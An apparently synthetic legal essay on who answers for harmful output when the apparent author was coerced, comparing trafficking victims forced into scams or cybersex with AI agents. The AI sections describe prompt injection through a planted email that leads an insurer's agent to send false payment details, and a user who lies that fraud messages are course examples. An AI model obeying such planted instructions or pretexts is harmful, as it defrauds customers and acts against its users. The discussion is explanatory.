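# Who answers for harmful output when the apparent author was coerced or manipulated: trafficked people and AI agents

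## The problem of the apparent author, and three cases to decide

Human trafficking is the crime of recruiting, moving or holding people to exploit them. Sometimes traffickers exploit victims by making them break the law. A man answers an advertisement for an office job, but is held in a guarded compound and made to write fraudulent messages to strangers. A woman performs sexual acts on camera under threat, in a country where selling such a stream is an offence. When the police trace the message or the video, they find the victim first.

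AI systems have begun to raise a similar problem. Companies let software agents send email and run programs for them. An outsider can sometimes plant instructions in the material an agent reads, and a customer can lie to it about what a task is for. The harmful message then comes from the agent and doesn't identify the person who caused it.

In each of these situations there is an *apparent author*, the person or system whose act visibly produced the harmful output, and a *controller*, the person who coerced, deceived or instructed the apparent author. Since 2000, trafficking law has been developing rules for what should follow when the two are different, but this work has barely started for AI agents.

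### Trafficking, forced criminality and cybersex trafficking

Article 3 of the United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), which lawyers usually call the Palermo Protocol, contains the internationally accepted definition of trafficking. For an adult victim, it requires an act, a means and a purpose. The act is recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person. The means is something such as force, threats, abduction, fraud, deception, the abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or a payment to someone who controls the person. The purpose must be exploitation, which includes at least sexual exploitation, forced labour or services, slavery, servitude and the removal of organs. A prosecutor must prove all three elements, but the exploitation itself need not have begun, since the definition requires only the purpose.

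If the person is under eighteen, however, the act and the purpose are enough to establish trafficking, and nobody has to show that the trafficker threatened or deceived anyone.

The means of trafficking often cause confusion in adult cases, because many people imagine that victims are locked up. According to the CEDAW Committee's *General recommendation No. 38 on trafficking in women and girls* (2020), trafficking requires neither physical violence nor confinement. The committee, the UN body that monitors the main treaty on women's rights, had found in governments' reports that the most common means were the abuse of vulnerability and the abuse of power. Those reports are not a statistical count, but the finding makes sense given how broad "vulnerability" is. *Preventing and combating trafficking in human beings*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the EU's trafficking directive, defines it as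 having "no real or acceptable alternative but to submit to the abuse involved". A debt can put someone in that position. Once a trafficker has used such a means, the victim's agreement to the exploitation no longer counts in law.

*Forced criminality* means exploiting people by making them commit offences, such as online fraud, theft or drug dealing. The best-known setting is the scam compound. Recruiters look for people with degrees and good English, and UN News (2026) reports that the operators then lock them in, take their passports and phones, and use violence and debt bondage to make them defraud people around the world. ICAT, the group that coordinates the anti-trafficking work of UN agencies and other international bodies, puts the number of people forced to carry out such scams at hundreds of thousands in its statement *Forced into Crime* (2026).

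The share of detected trafficking victims who were forced to commit crimes has also risen, from 1% in 2016 to 6% in 2018 and 8% in 2022, according to UN figures in *Trafficking for forced criminality*, a page by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Some of that growth may come from police learning what to look for. The figures also leave out victims whom police book as ordinary fraudsters.

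The Protocol does not name forced criminality, but its list of forms of exploitation is only a minimum, and "forced labour or services" can cover work in a scam compound. The EU directive explicitly includes the exploitation of criminal activities. In June 2026 UN member states adopted a resolution that, as ICAT describes it, gives the first shared understanding of forced criminality, under which people who have to commit offences as a direct consequence of their trafficking are victims and states must treat them as such. The resolution does not bind criminal courts, so a defendant depends on national law and on how far it has adopted the non-punishment principle, the rule that trafficking victims are not punished for unlawful acts they committed because of their trafficking.

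In *cybersex trafficking*, victims have to perform sexual acts for a camera or a live stream. Lawyers have disagreed about whether "trafficking" fits a victim who never leaves home. Sabine Witting, who was handling such cases in southern Africa, argued that the offence requires movement, and proposed that courts treat isolating a victim through the internet as removing her from familiar surroundings. Nula Frei replied in 2017 on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog that the list of acts in the Protocol's definition omits the word "movement" and joins its items with "or", so harbouring a person is enough. Witting answered that one can only harbour somebody who has come from somewhere.

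Frei's reading fits the text better. She also showed that the disagreement matters because European law gives trafficking victims a right to identification, support and time to recover, while victims of cybercrime have no comparable rights. In practice, most OSCE participating states apply their ordinary trafficking laws to online cases, and the offence as defined in those laws doesn't mention technology.

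### What a court has to find before it convicts

A crime normally has two parts, an act and a mental element. In fraud, the act might be sending a message that tricks someone into paying, and the mental element is roughly that the sender knew the message was false and meant somebody to lose or gain by it. The prosecution has to prove both, and a defendant can dispute either. She did not commit the offence if someone else was using her account, or if she believed what the message said.

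Other answers admit the offence and then explain it. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner sorted them by imagining what people say when asked why they hit a man. One says he had to protect himself, which is a justification because he claims that hitting was the right thing to do. Another says he finally lost his temper, which is an excuse because he accepts that hitting was wrong but claims it was an understandable human reaction. A third says his new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing. That answer denies responsibility altogether, as a plea of insanity does.

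Gardner classes duress, the general defence for acts done under a serious threat, as an excuse. On his account, a man who writes scam messages because a guard will otherwise beat him did commit the act, and he knew the messages were lies. On this view, he should not be blamed, even though emptying a pensioner's savings account was wrong.

All these defences end in acquittal, but the differences between them matter to a trafficked defendant. An excuse applies to one person and leaves the act wrong, so whoever forced the act can still answer for a crime. An excuse is also considered late. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* puts the questions in order: whether the act broke a rule of criminal law, whether it was justified, and only then whether this actor is accountable. Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, likewise places both kinds of defence after an admission or a finding that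 the defendant committed the offence. By that stage a trafficking victim may have spent months in custody. If the excuse fails, Gardner notes, the same facts can still reduce the sentence, but the conviction stands.

One event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. In a criminal case, the state accuses someone of an offence, must meet a high standard of proof, and asks for punishment. In a civil case, the person who suffered the loss sues for money and usually has to show only that her account is more likely true than not. Civil liability often doesn't require an intention to harm, so a company may owe compensation for carelessness alone.

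### AI agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running programs, on someone's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent as working in a loop in which it takes in information about its surroundings, acts to pursue an objective, and then observes what its action changed. A person has to read and act on the text from a chatbot that only produces text, but an agent may act on its own output, so a bad output can cause harm without anyone having a chance to stop it.

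The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* puts it into service, and the *user* gives it tasks. One company can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a firm that buys access to a model and has its own staff use it is both deployer and user.

People get agents to do harm in two main ways. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, which the agent then follows against its user's wishes. It works because a language model receives both its user's request and the email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell an instruction from a passage that only looks like one. *Instructed misuse* is harmful use of an agent by the user or deployer it is working for, either openly or under a false story. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Riedl and Desai expect that this training will often work. A determined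 user who is refused can look for a model without such training, or lie about the purpose.

This difference determines where an investigator should look for the controller. In a prompt injection, the controller is an outsider, and the user's own instructions may have been harmless. If the agent was instructed to cause harm, the controller is the user or the deployer, who may well have left an account name and a payment record. An agent can also make a plain error. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, though nobody had manipulated it.

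An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, so no prosecutor can charge it and no court can order it to pay damages. Companies are legal persons and courts can fine them, but the law has not given software that status. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks courts are unlikely to treat AI agents as persons who can bear liability. The firm points to a Canadian tribunal that rejected an airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer about fares.

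A court must decide whether a trafficked person should answer for the act, and the risk is that it punishes a victim who should have gone free. An AI agent cannot be held responsible, so the question is who should be. The risk there is that the insurer blames the software company, the software company blames an attacker nobody can find, and the people who lost money get nothing.

### Three invented cases

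Case A concerns a woman who lives in a webcam house and owes money to the man who runs it. She streams paid sexual content through her account, which he controls. He takes most of what viewers pay and adds her rent to the debt, and she sees no way to leave while she owes him. Later he tells her to recruit a friend, and she sends the friend the same kind of offer that brought her to the house.

Real cases are much like this. INTERPOL's *Police ‘hackathon’ identifies sexual exploitation networks on content subscription sites* (2026) describes criminal groups that pose as modelling agencies, take over a victim's account, keep most of her earnings and press her for increasingly explicit material. *Exploitation in criminal activity*, on the Finnish trafficking information website ihmiskauppa.fi, tells a fictional story that draws on real events, about a young woman whose drug debt grows tenfold.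 Her creditors make her sell sex and steal, and she takes the blame for the crimes.

A webcam and a debt do not prove trafficking, however. Human Rights Watch's *Colombia* (2024) draws on interviews with 55 sex workers who had experience of webcam studios. All the models said they had chosen the work, but all also said that some of the conditions had surprised or misled them. For some, a small debt, together with a studio's refusal to hand over their account, had made it harder to leave. Nobody can tell whether the woman in case A has been trafficked without finding out how the debt affected her choices.

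Case B involves an insurer's email agent, which runs on another company's model. An outsider sends it a message with instructions planted in it. The agent follows them and sends false payment details to 4,000 customers. Sixty of them pay, losing 120,000 euros in total. The emails came from the insurer's own system, and no employee wrote them.

In Case C, a man subscribes to an AI agent that a company hosts online. He asks it for fraud messages, falsely saying that they are examples for a course on recognising fraud. The agent writes them, and he uses them to cheat people.

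Case A is the only one in which the apparent author could go to prison. In case B, no one involved knows the controller. In case C, the controller is the man at the keyboard, and the host has his subscription on record.

Whoever takes up such a case, whether as prosecutor, judge, regulator or incident investigator, meets the decisions in roughly this order:

1. Who was in control of the act?
2. Does it count that the apparent author seemed to consent?
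3. Which test excuses the apparent author, if any does?
4. Who stands behind the act, and can the law reach that person?
5. What do the deployer, the developer and the platform still owe?
6. What changes if a victim harmed someone else, or an agent recognised the harm?
7. How can a court or company put a wrong decision right, and who compensates the people who suffered the loss?

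## Why coerced victims of cybersex trafficking are prosecuted

In case A, the woman in the webcam house could face charges before anyone has looked into her debt. This is partly because of how legislatures have written the offences and partly because of what police find when they arrive. The CEDAW Committee warned in its general recommendation that justice systems may be more likely to violate trafficked women's rights than to protect them, citing the criminalisation of victims as an example. McAdam (2022), in *Implementation of the Non-Punishment Principle for Victims of Human Trafficking*, studied the ten states then in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, and held discussions with 196 people, most of them government officials. A senior Philippine official writes in a foreword to the study that victims may face prosecution over false documents, illegal border crossings and work in the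 sex industry, and sometimes as traffickers.

### Offences that cover the performer

In some countries, coerced webcam performers can be prosecuted because what they do closely fits the definition of an offence. The Philippines' Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 defines "cybersex" as wilfully engaging in, maintaining, controlling or operating a "lascivious exhibition of sexual organs or sexual activity" through a computer system, in return for money or some other benefit. The last three verbs describe running a webcam house, but "engaging in" can also cover performing in one. The performer and the operator face the same range of penalties, which is six to twelve years in prison, a fine of 200,000 to one million pesos, or both.

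Opponents challenged the Act in the Philippine Supreme Court, which suspended it within days of its taking effect and ruled on it in 2014, in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*. They argued that the definition could cover married couples and other consenting adults on a private video call. The Court upheld the offence but read it narrowly. It concluded from the legislature's deliberations that lawmakers had not meant to punish a private showing between two people, and that the offence requires an element of business. The Court read the offence as targeting online prostitution, pornography for payment and the "white slave trade", an old name for trafficking women into prostitution.

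That reading protects the couple on the video call, but it gives a trafficked performer much less protection, because her streams are a business even though she has no choice about taking part. Her lawyer could argue that the business belongs to the operator and only he engages in it, but the Court had no performer before it and did not settle the point. *Disini* therefore does not show how often Philippine prosecutors charge performers.

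The country's anti-trafficking law separately bars penalising trafficked people for acts they committed as a direct result of being trafficked or on a trafficker's orders. A trafficked performer should go free under that rule if someone recognises her as trafficked before the cybersex case ends.

Laws against child sexual abuse images can similarly be used against the children shown in them. In 2019 Maryland's highest court decided the case of a sixteen-year-old girl who had sent two friends a sexual video of herself. After the video spread through her school, she spoke to the school's police officer, believing he would help stop it. The state then brought a juvenile case against her for distributing child pornography. The court upheld the finding against her because the statute applied to any person who distributes such material and made no exception for the child in it. The judges acknowledged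 there might be good reasons to treat teenagers differently, but left that to the legislature. Washington State's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 2017 in the case of a seventeen-year-old boy who sent a picture of himself to an adult woman. Washington's legislature changed the law two years later.

No one was controlling either teenager. But a child who sends images because a blackmailer demands them commits the same outward act, and where the statute has no exception, she depends on a prosecutor being willing to drop the case. The CEDAW Committee wants states never to criminalise or detain trafficked girls. National law can be less clear about who the victim is. Indonesia's Pornography Law (Republik Indonesia, 2008) provides for counselling and recovery for every child who becomes a "victim or perpetrator" of pornography.

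### The Garut case

Article 8 of the same Indonesian law forbids anyone to become the object or model of pornographic content "deliberately or with their own consent". The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of five billion rupiah. Consent, which makes conduct lawful under many sexual offence laws, is one of two grounds for guilt under Article 8. In 2020 a court in Garut, West Java, imprisoned a woman of about twenty under the article. She said her husband had forced her to appear in sex videos.

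The fullest account of the case is *Stop Kriminalisasi Korban Kekerasan Seksual dalam Rumah Tangga* (2020), a brief that the Institute for Criminal Justice Reform (ICJR), an Indonesian legal-reform group, wrote to persuade the judges on her behalf. According to the brief, she married at sixteen. Her husband kicked her and shouted at her when she disobeyed, cut her off from family and friends, and controlled the money. After they divorced in February 2018, it emerged that he had been using her photograph on Twitter to advertise sexual services.

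ICJR describes two occasions when men paid for sex with her at a guesthouse and her former husband filmed it. Both times she objected to the camera, and he persuaded her by saying that nobody else would see the recording. The men paid him 1.9 million rupiah in total, and he gave her 800,000 of it. ICJR dates the first occasion to October 2018 and the second to December 2019, but the second date must be a mistake because he had died by then.

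On 4 August 2019 she reported to the Garut police that her former husband was spreading the videos. The police did not respond to her report, or to one from her mother. Nine days later the videos went viral, and the next day the police arrested her and her former husband. He died in September, before his trial began.

Prosecutors brought two alternative charges against her, producing pornography under Article 4 and appearing in it under Article 8, and then asked for five years in prison on the second. On 2 April 2020 the court convicted her under Article 8 and sentenced her to three years in prison and a fine of one billion rupiah (then worth between 60,000 and 70,000 US dollars), with three more months in custody if she did not pay. She said that two men who appeared in a video with her had paid her husband for her. They received shorter sentences of two years and nine months each, according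 to The Jakarta Post's *Lights, camera, prison!* (2020).

Both sides appealed. Women's groups meanwhile petitioned against her sentence, describing her as a victim of trafficking, sexual exploitation and domestic violence (Arbi, 2020, *Women's groups start online petition against sentence for sexual exploitation victim*). The High Court in Bandung upheld the judgment, and in May the prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court.

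Her supporters disagree on some of the facts. Her lawyer told reporters that she was a minor when the videos were made, in which case trafficking could have been proved without evidence of threats or deception. But she was eighteen at the first recording, according to ICJR's dates. Two legal scholars in Bandung, Al Fiqriyah and Setiadi (2023), write that she was still married at the time and gained nothing, but ICJR's chronology contradicts both points. None of this disproves her account of the violence. She could still have feared her former husband after the divorce, and he had kept more than half the money.

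### Two exemptions that did not help her

Indonesian statutes come with an official elucidation that explains each article. The elucidation to Article 8 exempts from punishment anyone who was forced, threatened, pressured, persuaded, tricked or lied to by another person, or who acted under another person's power. On the facts ICJR gives, several of these grounds apply to her.

Indonesia had a second exemption in its trafficking law (Republik Indonesia, 2007). Article 18 exempts victims from punishment for crimes that traffickers forced them to commit. The law defines trafficking much as the Palermo Protocol does, explicitly lists debt bondage among the means, and sets a penalty of three to fifteen years in prison.

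The elucidation did not protect her, partly because of how the charge was defined. According to Al Fiqriyah and Setiadi, the prosecution had to show that the defendant was a person, that she had deliberately or by consent become the object or model of pornographic content, and that she had carried out the act, ordered it or taken part in it. It did not have to show that she had not been forced, so a court could find every element proven without looking into the marriage. The judges found that she had taken part "deliberately". But someone who obeys out of fear also knows what she is doing, and in that sense acts deliberately, so the finding doesn't settle whether he coerced her.

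ICJR argued that she had not acted deliberately, because her former husband had lied to her about what he would do with the recordings. The exemption in the elucidation covers persuasion as well as lies, and it is not limited to lies about the filming itself. A prosecutor could reply that she knew the camera was running and that the lie concerned only what happened afterwards, but a court that took the elucidation seriously would at least have had to explain why the exemption did not cover her. ICJR accuses the judges of not having read the law in full.

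The brief also relies on a 2017 regulation in which Indonesia's Supreme Court told judges to look for unequal power and a history of violence whenever a woman comes before them. A psychologist testified at trial that the defendant had post-traumatic stress and that people who live with violence give in more easily to a partner's wishes. According to ICJR, neither the trial court nor the appeal court explored the point.

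Article 18 applies only if the court finds that someone trafficked the defendant. Her former husband was the obvious suspect, but he died before any court tried him. The article does not require a trafficker's conviction, but without one her lawyers would have had to prove trafficking during her pornography trial. ICJR, which supported her, asked the Supreme Court to acquit her because the prosecution had not proved the offence, or else to release her under the criminal code's general rule on irresistible force. It did not ask for release under Article 18. International law would not have required the court to release her either. As McAdam explains, the ASEAN convention on trafficking obliges states only to "consider" not holding victims liable.

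The woman then challenged Article 8 in the Constitutional Court of Indonesia. *Feeling Victimized, Defendant of Porn Video Case Files Judicial Review* (2020), by the court's press office, describes the first hearing. One of her lawyers argued that the article exposes people to prosecution even when someone has forced or deceived them, because force and deception are hard to prove. Another objected that Article 4 allows people to make such material for their own use, while Article 8 does not distinguish between private and commercial recordings. One of the judges said, "It is true that the Petitioner is a victim", but he asked whether the fault lay in the article or in how officials had applied it, because the court could strike down a law but could not retry her.

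On 25 November 2020, when the petitioner was already serving her sentence, the Constitutional Court of Indonesia (2020) rejected her petition in full. It held that Article 8 applies to "each person" and so does not discriminate against women, and that the legislature decides the penalties. It added that officials must be "more careful and cautious" in applying the article and in deciding who is a perpetrator and who is a victim.

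The following month Jakarta police named a female celebrity and her partner as pornography suspects after someone leaked a 19-second private video of them. Kamilla (2021), in *Preventing the Wrongful Criminalization of Online Gender-based Violence Victims*, reports that ICJR and the national women's commission both considered the woman a victim of the leak. Here too the police acted despite an exemption in the annex. They relied on Article 4, whose elucidation exempts people who make such material for themselves.

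### What the police can see

The main evidence in the Garut case was a film of the defendant. It proved that she had taken part but could not show what her former husband had done to her in the months before. He was dead by the time of her trial, and the evidence of his role was in his phone, his Twitter account and the money that men had given him.

Cybersex trafficking makes this imbalance worse because the controller can be elsewhere, even in another country. The CEDAW Committee points out that electronic currencies let people pay anonymously and hide where they are. The account on the streaming site, however, may well carry the performer's name and photograph. Case B has the same imbalance. The insurer's mail server holds 4,000 outgoing messages with false payment details, but the only trace of the outsider may be a few lines in a single incoming email.

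A victim could name the controller, but the committee found that survivors are often reluctant to do so because they fear retaliation, as well as detention, prosecution or deportation by the authorities. A state that prosecutes victims therefore loses some of the testimony it needs against traffickers. For this reason, the committee makes the state responsible for identifying victims, whether or not a woman describes herself as one. It also recommends that teams from several professions identify victims, and that police or immigration officers not lead this work alone.

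### Borders, raids and arrests

Foreign victims can break immigration law just by being in the country where the trafficker took them. The trafficker may have brought them in on a false document or a visa for other work, and the visa may have expired while they were held. An officer can establish an immigration offence from a passport in minutes, but a trafficking inquiry can take months. People who escape from scam compounds often face the same problem.

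The CEDAW Committee decided such a case against South Korea in 2023. Three women from the Philippines had entered the country on entertainment visas to work as singers, and a nightclub owner made them provide sexual services. After a raid on the club, the police investigated the women for prostitution, and the immigration authorities detained them and ordered their deportation. The committee found that South Korea had violated their rights, in part because its officials had failed to recognise them as victims of trafficking. The case did not involve webcams, but a woman who performs in a foreign webcam house would face the same risks. A woman whose trafficker controls her remotely in her own home does not depend on a visa, so she would not risk deportation.

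In its general recommendation, the committee asks states not to arrest, charge or punish trafficked women for irregular entry or stay, or for lacking documents. It also proposes a "firewall" between care and support services and both immigration enforcement and the criminal justice system, so that asking for help does not lead to deportation. It asks officials to screen migrant women who are already detained or suspected of an offence for trafficking, because some victims are detained before anyone asks how they entered the country.

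Police can make wrongful arrests during a raid even when they mean to rescue people. The CEDAW Committee condemns the use of anti-trafficking operations to justify violence against particular groups of women, and warns that raids on trafficking networks can lead to false charges, especially against women in prostitution. In the confusion of a raid, police can easily arrest the people on the premises, while the organiser may be elsewhere.

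Pressure to show results probably also contributes to these prosecutions, although it is harder to document than the wording of a statute because police seldom give it as a reason for an arrest. In Garut, the police did nothing for nine days after the woman's report, then made arrests within a day of the videos going viral. The timing hints at such pressure, although the videos also gave the police evidence they may not have had before. Even so, they could have used that evidence to investigate the man she had reported without also arresting her.

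### The reasons for charging performers

Public morals are one reason legislators and prosecutors don't excuse everyone who says that someone else was in control. The Indonesian law's stated aims include creating an ethical society, protecting citizens, "especially children and women", from pornography, and ending the commercialisation of sex. On that view, everyone who knowingly takes part in a sex video helps to cause the harm, even if someone else films it.

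Indonesia could have pursued those aims without punishing coerced performers. Article 9 of the same law forbids making another person the object or model of pornography, with a penalty of one to twelve years in prison, which is heavier than the performer's. The law also leaves officials considerable room for their own moral judgment. The monitoring centre of Indonesia's parliament, DPR RI, found the law's definition of pornography unclear and open to several interpretations.

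Prosecutors also fear false claims. Three weeks before the verdict, according to The Jakarta Post, an official of the Garut prosecutor's office said that "the real victim here are the people" and asked why the defence had spoken of victims only after the videos went viral. The fear is reasonable in general, because a performer who faces ten years in prison has a motive to claim falsely that someone controlled her, and if the person she accuses has died, he cannot dispute it. Some performers also choose the work, as the webcam models interviewed by Human Rights Watch in Colombia said they had.

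In this case, though, the defendant had gone to the police before the videos went viral, which partly answers the official's question. According to ICJR, both the indictment and a police witness confirmed this. Her report was about the spread of the videos, so it does not prove that he had forced her to appear in them, but it does show that she complained about him when she had no charge to escape. Fear of invented stories is a good reason to test a defendant's account against such evidence, but it cannot justify skipping that test.

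The third concern is that an exemption would help recruiters. Some victims go on to recruit others, as the woman in case A does, and an organiser who knew the law excused every coerced performer could tell all his staff to plead coercion. Prosecution might also deter willing performers, leaving organisers with fewer people to film.

That argument assumes that imprisoning performers hurts the organiser, but often it does not, because he can replace them. Indonesia's representative on ASEAN's human rights commission writes in a foreword to McAdam that she had received reports of traffickers deliberately putting victims at risk of prosecution. A trafficker who can let his victims take the punishment has little to fear from a law against performing. He can even use that law to threaten a woman, by telling her that she, not he, will go to prison if she calls the police.

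### How often it happens

Nobody has counted how many victims of cybersex trafficking have been prosecuted. The evidence that it happens comes from individual cases, such as the one in Garut, and from UN documents such as the CEDAW Committee's recommendation, which describes the problem but does not quantify it. Court statistics are of little help because they usually classify people by offence, so a victim convicted of pornography appears as a pornography offender.

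The best-known figure on the prosecution of trafficking victims in general comes from a US survey of 457 survivors of sex and labour trafficking by Polaris, which operates the country's trafficking hotline. According to Polaris' *Information Center*, 90 percent of those with a criminal record linked at least some of it to their trafficking. For a majority of survivors, the record had created obstacles to work, housing, education or custody of their children.

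The 90 percent is a share of the survivors who had a criminal record. Polaris does not say alongside the figure how many of the 457 had one, so it cannot show what proportion of trafficking victims end up with a record. The survey relied on survivors' own accounts of what caused their records. Nobody has a complete list of trafficking victims to sample at random, and people still under a trafficker's control, or who have never thought of themselves as trafficked, are unlikely to take part. The figure also combines sexual exploitation with forced labour and does not separate out people whose traffickers put them on camera. It is still good evidence that American survivors' criminal records are often linked to their trafficking. Polaris published it to support the Trafficking Survivors Relief Act, a bill to let survivors clear federal criminal records, which Congress has since passed.

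Indonesia's national women's commission received 940 reports of online gender-based violence in 2020, up from 241 the year before, as Kamilla notes. These reports come from people who say that someone harmed them, and the total does not show how many complainants later became suspects. Devi and Floranti write in *Problematika Penerapan Pasal 4 Ayat (1) dan Pasal 8* that people who never agreed to the making or sharing of sexual images "often" end up in the role of perpetrator under the Pornography Law. Measuring how often this happens would require checking the case file of each person convicted under Articles 4 and 8 to see who made the recording and under what conditions.

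## Establishing who was in control

A rule that excuses trafficking victims only helps people the authorities have recognised as victims, as the defendant in Garut found. So the first question must be who controlled the apparent author. It is also easier to answer early, before a frightened suspect pleads guilty or a mail server deletes old messages.

### The duty to ask before charging

In May 2009 police with a drugs warrant entered a house in Cambridge that held 420 cannabis plants. The only person inside was a fifteen-year-old Vietnamese boy with a mobile phone and £100 in cash. He told them that his adoptive father had smuggled him into the country, and that two Vietnamese people he met on arrival had taken him to the house. About two weeks earlier, officers answering a burglary report in London had found another Vietnamese boy hiding near a cannabis factory. He was about seventeen,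 though he first gave a year of birth that made him twenty years older. He said the factory door was locked from the outside, nobody paid him, and a man had threatened him with death if he stopped working.

Prosecutors charged both boys with involvement in producing cannabis, without first referring them to the officials who identify trafficking victims. Both pleaded guilty on their lawyers' advice. The officials later concluded that both boys were trafficking victims, but the prosecution service stood by its decisions. The officials reached their conclusion about the Cambridge boy before he was sentenced. He received twenty months in a young offenders' institution, and the other boy received an eighteen-month detention and training order. The Court of Appeal in London dismissed their appeals.

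In *V.C.L. and A.N. v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time on the prosecution of trafficking victims. The judgment rests on Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits slavery and forced labour and which the court had already applied to trafficking. Once the authorities know, or ought to know, of circumstances that raise a credible suspicion that a suspect is a trafficking victim, trained assessors must promptly assess him. Prosecutors should, as far as possible, wait for that assessment before deciding whether to prosecute. They may disagree with it, but only for clear reasons that are consistent with the international definition of trafficking.

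The court found that Britain had breached Article 4 in both cases. British prosecutors' own guidance had identified Vietnamese children as a vulnerable group, so finding a boy in a cannabis factory should have led to an assessment. When prosecutors later disputed that the Cambridge boy was a victim, they pointed to his phone, his cash and the ordinary house he was living in. The court held that such details could not by themselves disprove trafficking. It also found that Britain had breached the boys' right to a fair trial. Without an assessment, they could not obtain evidence that might have been fundamental to their defence, and they pleaded guilty without knowing all the facts.

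The government argued that the boys had given up their right to complain. Both had lawyers when they pleaded guilty, and the Cambridge boy had turned down a judge's offer to let him apply to withdraw his plea. He had also told a lawyer that he was not afraid of the traffickers. The court rejected the argument because the state's duty arises from the circumstances, whether or not the victim complains. Children in particular may not know that what happened to them counts as trafficking, or may be too afraid to tell anyone, and a duty that depended on complaints would protect them less.

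States may still prosecute trafficking victims under the judgment. The court did not decide whether these two prosecutions were justified. It called the breaches essentially procedural and awarded each applicant 25,000 euros, plus costs. A suspect therefore gains a right to a competent inquiry, which may end in a charge. In case A, police who learn that a man runs the webcam house, controls the account and holds the woman's debt should ask for an assessment, even if she insists she is there by choice.

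### The official finding and the jury

In Britain the Home Office, the interior ministry, makes this assessment through the National Referral Mechanism. According to the Home Office's *Modern slavery* (2026), police forces, local authorities and certain charities can refer a possible victim. Officials first decide whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is a victim. If there are, the person can get support while officials look further. Officials then decide whether it is more likely than not that the person is a victim, which is called the "conclusive grounds" decision. Guidance from 2021 allowed five days for the first decision and at least 45 for the second.

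For years the system was much slower than that. Referrals rose from 3,804 in 2016 to 23,411 in 2025; the Home Office's annual *Modern slavery* summary (2026) gives the 2025 figure. At the end of 2022, 29,275 people were waiting for a final decision. By March 2026 that had fallen to 4,726, and the typical waiting case was 53 days old, down from 678 days in June 2024, according to Human Trafficking Experts' *National Referral Mechanism Statistics UK, First Quarter 2026* (2026). The delays also held up criminal cases, because prosecutors normally wait for the decision. Some defendants spend that time in custody.

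The jury may not hear even a finding in the defendant's favour. In *R v Brecani* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, a seventeen-year-old who had delivered cocaine for a gang in Essex relied on a statutory defence for trafficking victims. He said a man had arranged his journey from Albania, told him he owed £15,000 for it, and threatened to kill him and his family if he did not work off the debt. During the trial, the Home Office decided he was a victim of forced criminality. The official who made the decision had noticed many inconsistencies in his story but accepted his explanations for them.

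The official had not seen the contents of the defendant's phone, which included tickets for journeys he denied making, a cheerful video from the time when he said he was captive, and messages about getting a job with the man he accused. He had also saved a note on what to tell the police if they caught him. The note is ambiguous because traffickers sometimes coach their victims, but the tickets and messages were harder to reconcile with his account. The jury convicted him without hearing of the Home Office's decision.

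The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was right to exclude the Home Office's finding on whether the defendant had been trafficked. In an English criminal trial, witnesses normally describe what they saw or heard, and only experts may give opinions, and only on subjects outside the jury's knowledge. The court found that the Home Office's caseworkers were junior civil servants doing an administrative job and did not count as experts on trafficking. The jury decides whether to believe a defendant. An expert may still testify, for instance about the cultural background to a case, and prosecutors must still consider the Home Office's finding when they decide whether to go ahead.

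Five months earlier, the High Court had reached the opposite conclusion, as The 36 Group's *36 Crime Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) recounts. The defendant in that case had not testified, and the official finding helped to establish the defence. After *Brecani*, a defendant who is too frightened to testify can no longer rely on the finding to support her account. *R v Brecani*, by YJLC, a legal centre for young defendants, calls the ruling a major setback for exploited children. That criticism is fair, but a jury might have given the official conclusion too much weight, since the caseworker knew less than the jurors did. The better remedy is to give caseworkers the phone data before they decide.

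### Screening people who leave scam compounds

Most people who get out of a scam compound never receive an effective assessment, according to *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a study by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). OHCHR staff interviewed 19 survivors from ten countries remotely between July and September 2025, reviewed 15 further survivor statements, and drew on the published testimony of 30 more people. The study cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations, including those who joined willingly.

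The nineteen interviews show how screening fails, though not how often. Survivors said police arrested them as soon as they got out, and immigration authorities held them for anything from days to many months. Organisations in Thailand reported helping about 34 returnees whom police had arrested, some of whom spent years in detention. In July 2025 a court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of them of charges including cybercrime and human trafficking.

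The survivors' accounts also explain why evidence of control is so often missing. Compound operators commonly confiscated phones, so a worker may leave without the kind of record that decided *Brecani*. Some victims had to open bank accounts, which the operators then used for fraud, so the money trail leads to the victim. One man told OHCHR that during his rescue a police translator instructed him to write that nobody had beaten or abused him. An investigator could later take that statement as the victim's own written evidence that he had not been coerced.

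South Korea has treated its returnees as suspects from the outset. On 18 October 2025, a charter flight brought home 64 South Koreans whom Cambodia had detained over scam operations. Cambodian police had arrested 59 of them in raids and rescued the other five after they reported being held against their will, according to The Nation Thailand's *64 Koreans linked to online scams repatriated from Cambodia*. South Korean police reportedly took all 64 into custody on the plane and, according to Newsday, held them on arrival while investigating whether each had joined voluntarily or been forced.

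Within three days, courts had issued arrest warrants for 49 of them and were considering ten more. The remaining five may have been the people who had asked for rescue, but the matching numbers do not prove it. Interpol was already seeking several of the group, which was a reason to hold them. In January 2026 another flight brought back 73 people, and Financial News (2026) reported that courts had issued warrants for them before they landed. *Ten Repatriated Members of "Cambodia No-Show Scam" Ring Get Five to Nine Years* (Kim, 2026), a *Busan Ilbo* report, describes the sentences that a Busan court gave ten of the January returnees in October. None of this shows that those ten were victims, but issuing warrants before a flight lands makes it harder for investigators to consider with an open mind whether the people on board were coerced.

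South Korean law allows lighter sentences for trafficking victims. Hong (2026) reports in the *Segye Ilbo* article *Sentence Reductions for Trafficking Victims Exist but Are Rarely Applied* that courts rarely apply the rule and that investigators have no system for checking early on whether a suspect might be a victim.

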